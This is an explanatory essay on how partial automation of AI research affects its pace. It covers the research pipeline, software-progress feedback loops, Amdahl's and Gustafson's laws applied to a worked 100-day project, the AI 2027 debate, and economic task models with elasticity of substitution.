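# Partial automation and bottleneck tasks in AI research

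## How AI research is done and what automating it would mean

Partial automation of AI research means that AI systems do some of the work of producing better AI systems while people do the rest. This is already happening at the companies that build the most capable language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write text and computer code. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, AI writes much of the code and helps run the experiments. People still choose what to work on and decide which results to believe. How much faster AI improves as a result depends heavily on the tasks that AI does badly and on the steps that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for a large model to finish training. Either can become a bottleneck task, which limits the pace of the research however fast the other steps become.

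### From an idea to a released model

The AI research pipeline is the series of steps that leads to a better model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that much of the labor in this pipeline goes into adding one more improvement to one of the company's core models. The hypothetical example below shows what that work involves.

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word across trillions of words in random order. A researcher might suspect that the model would learn more if proofs and computer code came mostly towards the end. A person still usually decides whether such an idea deserves time and machines ahead of the team's other ideas. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of its coding agents in 2026. (An agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results.) But AI has shown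 some ability to judge research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

The hunch then needs an experiment that could prove it wrong. The obvious design is to train two small models that differ only in the order of their training text. Someone must still decide how small the models should be, how much text to train them on, which tests to compare them on, and how many times to repeat the comparison to avoid mistaking a lucky result for a gain. People and AI share this step. AI increasingly does the coding that follows. An agent can rewrite the program that feeds text to the model, write the tests and fix the bugs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar division of work in an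 interview relayed by The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* (2026). He said AI took a weekend to do experiments that used to take him a week to code, but he would not let it design a complex system by itself.

The test runs come next. A small run can be as simple as running the code. A large one has to be spread over many machines, and whoever monitors it needs rules of thumb and sometimes has to step in mid-run. Agents do much of this monitoring. When the runs finish, the model trained on the reordered text scores slightly higher. Agents draw the graphs and look for patterns across runs, but the researcher decides what to conclude. The text placed late in training may have happened to resemble the test questions, or the gain may be real but shrink as models grow.

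A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team repeats the comparison at several increasing sizes and extrapolates. These larger tests use far more computing power than the first ones, and people decide which ideas get them. If the change still looks useful, engineers and agents prepare for the full training run. They sort the full body of text and build reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with an automatic scorer. After learning from the text, the model practises on these tasks and earns rewards. An environment for programming might contain a broken program and a set of checks that a correct repair would pass.

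Finally, the idea goes into a core training run along with many others. This stage is mainly computation, and the run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People and agents watch for faults and unsafe behavior and test the finished model. People then decide whether to release it.

Real research is less orderly than this. Researchers return to the design after seeing results, and one team's data problem delays another team's run. But the steps still depend on one another, and OpenAI points out that failure at any of them can constrain the entire loop. OpenAI classifies the work using a list of six phases from the research organization Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use four activities, with no separate entry for communication.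 The choice of list matters because any claim that AI can do a certain percentage of research tasks depends on what counts as a task.

### Labor, computing power and data

The pipeline has three inputs. Research labor is all the deciding, designing, coding and checking in the example. Data includes the text that models learn from, demonstrations by human experts, and the environments. Computing power, or compute, is the work that specialized chips do, and it has three uses. Training compute produces the models that a company means to use or sell. Experiment compute tests ideas, as with the pairs of small models above. Inference compute runs trained models, whether they answer customers or act as researchers. To the extent that the same chips can serve all three uses, a company that runs more agents has less compute left for the experiments those agents propose. Outsiders know little about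 how companies divide their compute, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues list this division among the things that companies should start to track.

Inference compute is unusual because it can turn into labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can do about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The chips can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), and in one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. By comparison, OpenAI and its rivals employ thousands of researchers.

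The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computation to run than today's systems, which could easily be wrong at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case in which an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computation needed should fall as the software becomes more efficient, so this problem is more likely to delay a huge automated workforce than to prevent it.

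### Software progress and the feedback loop

Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods on unchanged hardware. The reordered text would count, and so would a better environment or a cheaper way of running a finished model. Forethought separates gains in efficiency, where a new system matches an old one with less compute, from gains in capability, where it does something the old one could not. Each kind of gain can be partly converted into the other. For example, a company that halves the cost of training can spend the saving on a bigger model.

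Efficiency is the easier of the two to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a more recent figure of about four and a half months. Neither number isolates software progress perfectly, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of what looks like software progress would therefore not have appeared without the growth in hardware.

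Better AI can speed up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Such feedback loops are common in technology. For example, engineers use computers to design faster computer chips. The loop is unusually quick for software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centers take years. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without more hardware. A feedback loop can also be much weaker and speed up progress only a little.

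Once AI does all the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total effort put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In Forethought's toy model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the number of researchers that the same chips can run. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, so progress slows down (r is about 0.6). If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up (r is about 1.7).

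Chan, Winter and colleagues state the same condition as an equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is software quality, E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor adds, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1. They use Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis of historical data, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average of these estimates, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

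This striking result rests on thin evidence. The 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data. It also assumes that E grows in proportion to A. If people must still do even a small part of the research, doubling the quality of AI may not double the research labor, and the condition on r no longer determines the outcome.

### Two yardsticks

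One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can run. By Chan, Winter and colleagues' reading of METR's data, horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

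METR's recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The task set has few long tasks, and METR had to guess how long many of them take a person because nobody had been timed doing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's revision in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding.

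The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale. A statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. Systems can therefore be compared even if they never took the same tests. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI, and 16.4 a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The points have no natural unit, so models could gain them steadily while their usefulness in a laboratory grows at an increasing or decreasing rate.

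Both measures lean towards tasks whose answers a program can check, because those make good tests. Epoch AI itself warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Claude Opus 4.6 reached its estimated 12-hour horizon early in the year, yet in October OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished only 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is loose, since the models and the definitions of success differ, but the gap is large enough to give Naam's argument some support.

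### Code, tasks and speed

The 46% figure refers to tasks, and it is easy to confuse with the share of code that AI writes or the speed at which AI improves. The share of code is the highest of these figures and the least informative. At Anthropic it had passed 80% of approved code by May 2026, by the company's own count. In the example of the reordered text, AI could write every line and the team would still wait just as long for the training runs. People also tend to produce more code when it takes less effort. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to count but that its relation to research progress is uncertain.

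The share of tasks that AI can do is a more relevant measure, but it averages very different tasks. The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), where the rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve, so the same percentage in March and October may not describe the same work. The share also depends on whether one counts tasks or the hours they take, because counting tasks gives a small errand the same weight as a decision about research direction.

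The overall speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI assistance. The feedback loop depends on this quantity, but nobody can observe it directly, because that would require watching the same laboratory work without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes as close to measuring it as any outside study has. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most but not all of the change to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own gain at up to twelve times. Those answers are closer to a measure of labor uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.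 METR gave the polls little weight and pointed out that a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

So a laboratory can have AI write nearly all its code and finish about half of its shorter tasks while, at the same time, progress runs at perhaps double the old pace. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could still increase. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much research might accelerate before full automation.

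Partial automation could plausibly speed up AI research a good deal because, as Forethought observes, people could concentrate on the few steps that still need them. But concentrating on a step shortens it only so far, and Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge a lack of data on which tasks will resist automation and how much they would hold back the rest. It is therefore unclear how much the pace of research would change if AI took over most of the steps but not all of them.

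## Amdahl's law and why the speedup stays low until automation is nearly complete

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. It comes from a 1960s debate about computer design. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed with the many engineers who expected the next big gains to come from connecting many processors to work on one problem. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in practice were "housekeeping", managing data rather than doing the calculation itself, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. These instructions also seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share them.

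Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, which made up 40% of the work, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Even if everything else took no time, these reductions would make the computer only five to seven times faster. Halving the housekeeping leaves 20% of the original work, so the job runs five times faster. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, so the job runs seven and a half times faster. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

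### The formula

The 1967 paper contained no equations, but its argument fits into one line of algebra. Suppose that a process takes one unit of time, and that a share p of this time goes to steps that AI can make s times faster. Those steps now take p/s. The other steps still take 1 − p, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

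As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If AI can speed up the tasks that take 90% of a process's time, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, because the other 10% still takes as long as before.

| Share of time accelerated (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
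| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The speedup in the last column stays low for most of the way and then climbs steeply. Automating the first 90% of the time raises it from 1 to 10, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 to 100. In a 100-day project, the first change saves 90 days and the second saves only four, but those four are most of the five days that were left. A laboratory that could finish 20 projects in the time it once needed for one can now finish 100. The first change still multiplies the speedup by more, tenfold against fivefold, but it takes 90 percentage points of automation instead of four. The slope of the curve is 1/(1 − p)², so the first percentage point adds about 0.01 to the speedup, going from 90% to 91% adds about 1.1, and going from 98% to 99% adds 50.

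The speedup climbs steeply near full automation only if the automated steps take almost no time. If AI is only ten times faster than people, going from 95% to 99% automation raises the speedup from 6.9 to 9.2, and complete automation gives only 10. With p at 99% and s at 10, a 100-day project takes 10.9 days, and the automated steps account for 9.9 of them, so a faster AI would help much more than automating the last 1%. The automated steps take more than half the time whenever s is below p/(1 − p), which is 9 when p is 90% and 99 when p is 99%, so the AI's speed matters more as research gets closer to full automation.

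Different steps will also speed up by different amounts. The new total time, as a fraction of the original, is the sum of each step's original share divided by its speedup. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asked experts how plausible it was that AI could make cognitive tasks about 100 times faster and physical tasks about 25 times faster, figures taken from optimistic scenarios. With those speedups, a project whose time was split evenly between the two would become 40 times faster, and physical work would take up 80% of the remaining time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a related result for AI research with a more elaborate economic model. In that model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over more tasks and to do more work per unit of compute, and fast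 progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

### A research project in days

Suppose the earlier project, which tested whether a language model learns more when proofs and code come late in its training text, takes 100 days without AI. The split of those days below is invented to show how the bottleneck moves.

| Step | Without AI | AI codes and analyzes | AI also designs and judges |
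| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the idea and design the test | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Write and debug the code | 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Train the small models | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Analyze the results | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Train the larger models | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Judge whether the gain is real | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total days** | **100** | **55** | **37** |
| **Speedup** | **1** | **1.8** | **2.7** |

First, AI takes over the coding and the analysis and does both ten times faster. Together they used to take 50 days and now take five, so the project finishes in 55 days. Coding was the longest step and is now 6% of the total. The training runs take as long as before, but their share of the total has risen from 30% to 55%. Making the AI a hundred times faster than a person at coding and analysis, instead of ten, would save only another four and a half days.

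Next, AI also takes over the design and the final judgment, again at ten times human speed. This saves 18 more days and makes the project 2.7 times faster than it was originally. Making the AI even faster would help very little, because 30 of the remaining 37 days go to training models. Unless the training runs become shorter or fewer, the speedup cannot exceed 3.3.

Anthropic has reported such a shift in its own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not review code as quickly as its model Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that this had already happened and that Anthropic called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

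### How well the formula fits research

The formula adds up the time for each step, which is correct only if each step finishes before the next begins. In practice, a researcher can start a second project while the models for the first one train. Suppose the machines can handle only one project at a time. Without AI, each project needs 70 days of the researcher's time and 30 days on the machines, so the team finishes one every 70 days. Once AI does the coding and analysis, the researcher's part falls to 20 days and the machines become the limit, at one project every 30 days. The speedup is 2.3, higher than the 1.8 in the table. It stays at 2.3 even when AI also takes over design and judgment, because the machines are no faster.

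Running projects so that they overlap also does not shorten any single project. This matters when the next idea depends on the last result, as it often does in research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, and that tests of AI on research engineering do not account for this delay.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the unaccelerated steps take as long as before. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between serial and parallel work among the formula's premises, and argues that it no longer describes modern computers. In research, the unaccelerated steps can easily grow longer. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes how this could happen in chip design, where an AI agent can propose more variants than the engineers and testing tools can check. The number of candidates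 then rises while the number of accepted changes falls. If the AI's code in the 100-day project were so hard to follow that the final judgment took 20 days instead of ten, the project would take 65 days and the speedup would drop from 1.8 to 1.5.

Coordination reduces the speedup further. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) points out that the derivation neglects the time processors spend communicating and waiting for one another. Amdahl did consider such overhead, and estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. A team of people and agents similarly spends time explaining tasks to one another and merging their work.

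The share p is a share of the time the work took before AI helped, and it is easy to use a share of the steps by mistake. Coding and analysis are two of the six steps in the table but take half of the time, so using one third for p would give a ceiling of 1.5 instead of 2. Near full automation, an error in p changes the ceiling much more. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that meant 9% of the time, the ceiling would be about 11, and if it meant 1%, 100.

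Nobody outside the companies knows the real shares, and the companies may not know them either. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, found too little research or data to support a widely accepted picture of what AI research consists of. It adds that the usual lists cover only the core of the work. A laboratory must also raise money, hire people and obtain hardware, and a delay in any of these can hold up the research.

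### Doing more work instead of the same work faster

Amdahl's formula compares two ways of doing the same job. John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, thought this was the wrong comparison. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), he reported results from running three physics problems on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 for those shares, but Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

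The team got these results by making the problems bigger. Scientists with a faster computer rarely run the old simulation in less time. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and they wait about as long as before. Most of the extra work can run in parallel, while the serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one processor would need for the bigger job. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the answer is

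scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) · s′

For a research team, N corresponds roughly to how many times faster AI does its part. Suppose the team always works for 100 days and spends 50 of them on the slow steps. In the other 50, AI codes and analyzes ten times faster than people could. People alone would need 50 days for the slow steps and 500 for the rest, or 550 in all, so the scaled speedup is 5.5. Amdahl's formula gives only 1.8 for a job that was half coding and analysis before AI.

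The formulas do not contradict each other. Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that they are mathematically identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. For example, AI can accelerate 500 days of the 550-day job, or 91%, and Amdahl's formula with that share and s = 10 also gives 5.5. Gustafson's number is higher because his formula is applied to a job with more coding and analysis.

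The disagreement is about whether the bigger job is worth doing. A finer grid usually makes a physics simulation more accurate. Ten times as much code and analysis around the same few training runs could catch mistakes or reveal patterns the team would have missed, but it is unlikely to produce ten times as many discoveries. Testing many more variants would also require more training runs. Laboratories can shift effort toward tasks that AI has sped up, but the benefit depends on how useful the extra work is.

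Anthropic's figures show how increased output can overstate a research speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Some of the extra code did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In one month, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. If nobody would otherwise have done this work, the fixes made the system more reliable without saving four years of research.

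### A bet against Amdahl's law

The best-known argument over Amdahl's law in AI forecasting concerns AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI quickly takes over AI research. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), software engineer Steve Newman noted that the forecast's median estimates add up to well over a century of human work before AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task. The forecast fits this work into a few years by assuming that AI will speed up research, eventually by a factor of as much as 2,000.

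Newman objected that such a multiplier requires AI to accelerate nearly every detail of research. By Amdahl's formula, a 2,000-fold speedup is possible only if at most 0.05% of the original time goes unaccelerated. In a 100-day project with eight-hour days, that is 24 minutes. Besides experiments, research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests for models and checking the models for safety, and Newman expected some of these activities to be hard to automate.

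Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But if the AI's experiments were each three times as informative, research could progress up to six times faster. The formula omits this gain because it measures only time, not the quality of the results.

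Newman answered that the example works because it multiplies only two factors. Research involves many activities, and skill at one will not always make up for slowness at another. He also thought AI would learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

A commenter then suggested that AI might be best at the step that holds people back. In the commenter's example, research consists of 200 parallel activities, and people need one year for each of 199 of them and 100 years for the last. An AI that took twice as long as people on the easy ones but was 100 times faster at the hard one would finish everything in two years. Newman replied that no single activity holds up human research to that extent, and challenged the commenter to name one. In his own example, AI is superb at most of the 200 activities but no help with ten of them. If each of the ten takes at least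 0.1% of the work, those ten alone limit the speedup to a factor of 100.

The commenter was right that a bottleneck for people need not be a bottleneck for AI. But an AI's strengths offset its weaknesses only where better work at one step reduces the work needed at another. Choosing experiments better can reduce the number of training runs needed, but it does little to reduce the work of a safety test that every new model has to pass. Newman's example is therefore a good argument against a multiplier of 2,000, but a ceiling of 100 does not rule out the forecast's multipliers of 5 and 25 for earlier stages.

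Newman soon withdrew part of his argument in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), explaining that he had misread the forecast's milestones. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that excels at what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told him to interpret each milestone by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so that an AI qualifies only if it also beats people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Newman accepted that, under this reading, Amdahl's law would not limit progress after a milestone in the way he had claimed. But he thought the milestones might take longer to reach, because an AI with no such weakness is much harder to build.

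He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, because they leave no room for even minor shortages of compute, data or human expertise, though he admitted that his intuition might be wrong. One reply to Newman's follow-up challenged that intuition by asking readers to imagine an AI company with only 300 researchers of ordinary skill, who think and write code 100 times slower than normal. The reply argued that this company would surely fall far behind, so a company with far more, better and faster researchers should race ahead.

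In the 100-day project, slowing the human steps has a much larger effect than speeding them up by the same factor. Making every human step 100 times slower stretches the total to 7,030 days, 70 times as long. Making every human step 100 times faster shortens it to 30.7 days, only 3.3 times faster, because the training runs take as long as before. The commenter doubted that the asymmetry was this strong, and it would be weaker if better researchers could learn as much from fewer runs. Another respondent guessed that much better judgment could make experiments on the same hardware more than 100 times as useful. The respondent based this on the impression that the best employees of AI companies use compute about ten times better than the median ones, and assumed that the trend continues far beyond human ability, where nobody has evidence.

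### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's argument to the decisions that people still have to make. The model treats a task as a series of E small decisions. For a fraction ν of them (the Greek letter nu), the AI cannot predict what the person wants, and Liang calls these decisions novel. People must make the novel decisions, check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and divide the work into pieces. Liang assumes that each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task, so total human effort is

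H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better AI makes the number in brackets smaller, but a task twice as long still takes people twice as much work. In Liang's comparison with Amdahl's formula, ν takes the place of 1 − p. If 90% of scientific work is routine, AI can make science at most about ten times faster.

That comparison overstates the gain from AI, according to the model itself. In one of Liang's simulations, only 10% of the decisions are novel and the AI gets 95% of the routine ones right. Human effort still comes to 0.38 per decision, where 1 stands for working without AI, so the speedup is capped at about 2.7 instead of 10. Most of the human effort goes to correcting mistakes, since correcting each one takes twice as much effort as making a novel decision. When 80% of the decisions are novel, effort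 rises to about 2, so people would do better to work alone. As Liang acknowledges, these simulations only work out what the assumptions imply, but they show how a modest error rate can cancel much of the gain from automation.

Liang's boldest claim is that nothing lies between human effort that grows in proportion to the task and an AI that needs only a fixed amount of human help. The claim follows from five assumptions, and Liang explains what would happen if each one failed:

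- The decisions are independent. In practice one instruction can settle many smaller questions, which would cut human effort considerably and might let it grow more slowly than the task.
- Each decision is either novel or routine. If the AI could partly guess the novel ones, people would have less to do, but their effort would still grow with the task.
- People have to inspect the output. Automatic tests and formal proofs can replace much of this work in programming and mathematics.
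- People know what they want at the start. In exploratory research they often find out along the way, which keeps them more involved. An AI that pursued its own goals would not need their instructions at all.
- The AI does not learn during the task. If it did, the share of novel decisions could shrink as the work went on, and human effort could grow only with the logarithm of the task's length.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during the task. The first assumption also looks weak for AI research, where a decision to pursue one method can determine what a team does for months. And the bottleneck limits research only while people have to supply the new ideas. Liang argues that adding more AI agents would not speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the last. But he accepts that an AI could get through a year of these insights in a few days if it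 could have them itself and think 100 times faster than a person.

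## The fixed number of human researchers and how far AI work can substitute for theirs

Amdahl's law leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. In the 100-day project, the researchers who used to write the code could help design the next test or judge its results, so the slow steps would have more people working on them. Economists' model of automation that includes this movement of labor usually gives a higher limit on the speedup than Amdahl's law, but how much higher depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI research.

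### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model production as many tasks, each done by either people or machines. They built the model for whole economies and then applied it to research. They noted that machines had already taken over parts of their own work as economists, such as typing papers and solving mathematical problems. Tadepalli adapts the model to AI research by replacing the machines with AI systems that run on a fixed stock of chips.

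Suppose a laboratory's research consists of ten equally demanding tasks, and ten of its 100 researchers work on each. AI then learns to do nine of the tasks, and can do as much of them as the laboratory wants. All 100 researchers move to the tenth task, which now gets ten times as much labor. How much more research the laboratory produces depends on how far a huge supply of work on the first nine tasks can make up for a limited supply on the tenth.

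Simpler models add up all research labor into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so keeps the tasks separate. In the task model, running more copies of an AI does not help with a task that the AI cannot do at all.

### The elasticity of substitution

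Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a bakery pays for bakers and oven time. If oven time becomes 1% cheaper relative to bakers' wages, the bakery will use about σ% more oven time per baker. At σ = 0, it uses the same amount of oven time per baker whatever the prices. At σ = 0.5, halving the relative price of oven time leads it to use about 41% more per baker. Its spending on oven time still falls relative to its spending on bakers, because the price fell by more than the use rose.

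When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Even with unlimited oven time, the bakery could make only so many loaves, because somebody has to shape the dough. When σ is above 1, the bakery could in principle manage without bakers. Aghion and colleagues consider a value below 1 the natural case for research. With a value above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and accumulating machines could make growth explode even if nobody automated another task.

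### The ceiling on research output

Let L be the number of researchers and α the automated share of tasks, with each task weighted by the labor it needs. If AI labor is unlimited, the most research that the laboratory can produce is

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Output is measured in units of what one researcher produces without AI, so the laboratory's original output is L. The formula combines two gains. First, researchers move to the tasks that remain, so each of those tasks has 1/(1 − α) times as many people. Second, the abundant output of the automated tasks multiplies total output by a further (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0 this second factor equals 1, so the total gain is 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit. In the laboratory with ten tasks, the first factor is 10. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the second is about 37, and the ceiling is about 366 times the original output.

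The second factor is easier to picture if the tenth task is choosing which ideas to pursue. With unlimited coding and analysis, a researcher could test many more ideas for each one chosen, so a mediocre choice would matter less. At σ = 0, the extra tests would be worthless because every discovery would need as much human choosing as before.

AI labor is not really unlimited. The figures from Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest an AI workforce very roughly 1,000 times the size of a leading company's research staff. If X is the amount of AI labor, measured in researchers, Tadepalli's formula for output is

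R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula applies while AI's labor per task is greater than the researchers'. Once AI can do enough tasks that this is no longer true, output is L + X. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the same staff produced without AI.

| σ | Ceiling at α = 50% | Ceiling at α = 90% | α = 90%, AI labor 1,000 times the staff |
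| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 207 |
| 0.83 | 59 | about 760,000 | about 530 |

The value of σ has a very large effect on the ceiling and a smaller one on what a real company could achieve. At σ = 0.83 the ceiling is so high that the amount of AI labor becomes the constraint, and output cannot exceed that of all the people and AI systems together. But even the last column ranges from 10 to about 530, so when AI can do 90% of the tasks, the model is compatible with either a modest speedup or a very large one.

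The ceiling also rises as AI learns new tasks. Each time the human share of tasks halves, the ceiling doubles at σ = 0 and rises about sixfold at σ = 0.61. Aghion and colleagues show that a constant number of researchers could therefore sustain exponential progress if AI kept taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If automation advanced once and then stopped, the long-run growth rate would normally return to its earlier level. Tadepalli's condition for a software intelligence explosion accordingly includes how fast the human share shrinks.

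Both formulas assume that every researcher is equally good at every human task, which overstates the laboratory's gain. Someone who has spent ten years making training code run faster may be of little help in choosing research directions. If only ten of the 100 researchers can do the tenth task well, moving the other 90 to it achieves much less than a tenfold gain. Those 90 could learn the task, but this takes time, and AI might take it over before they finish.

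### Weak links

Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. Models of this kind generally base σ on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the economy, and the 0.61 figure is not based on observations of AI researchers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue for a much lower σ, 0.3. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because the scarcest task then limits output. They cite a survey of earlier estimates that arrives at 0.3 for capital and labor, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They consider these figures upper bounds for σ in the task model. When machines get cheaper, businesses use more of them for tasks that machines already do and also hand over new tasks. The estimates for capital and labor capture both responses, while σ in the task model covers only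 the first. If this is right, 0.61 is probably too high even for the economy as a whole. At 0.3, the ceiling at 90% automation falls from 366 to 27.

Their other evidence is the share of American business income that pays for computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown immensely. If businesses could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have used so much more of it that its share of income would have risen.

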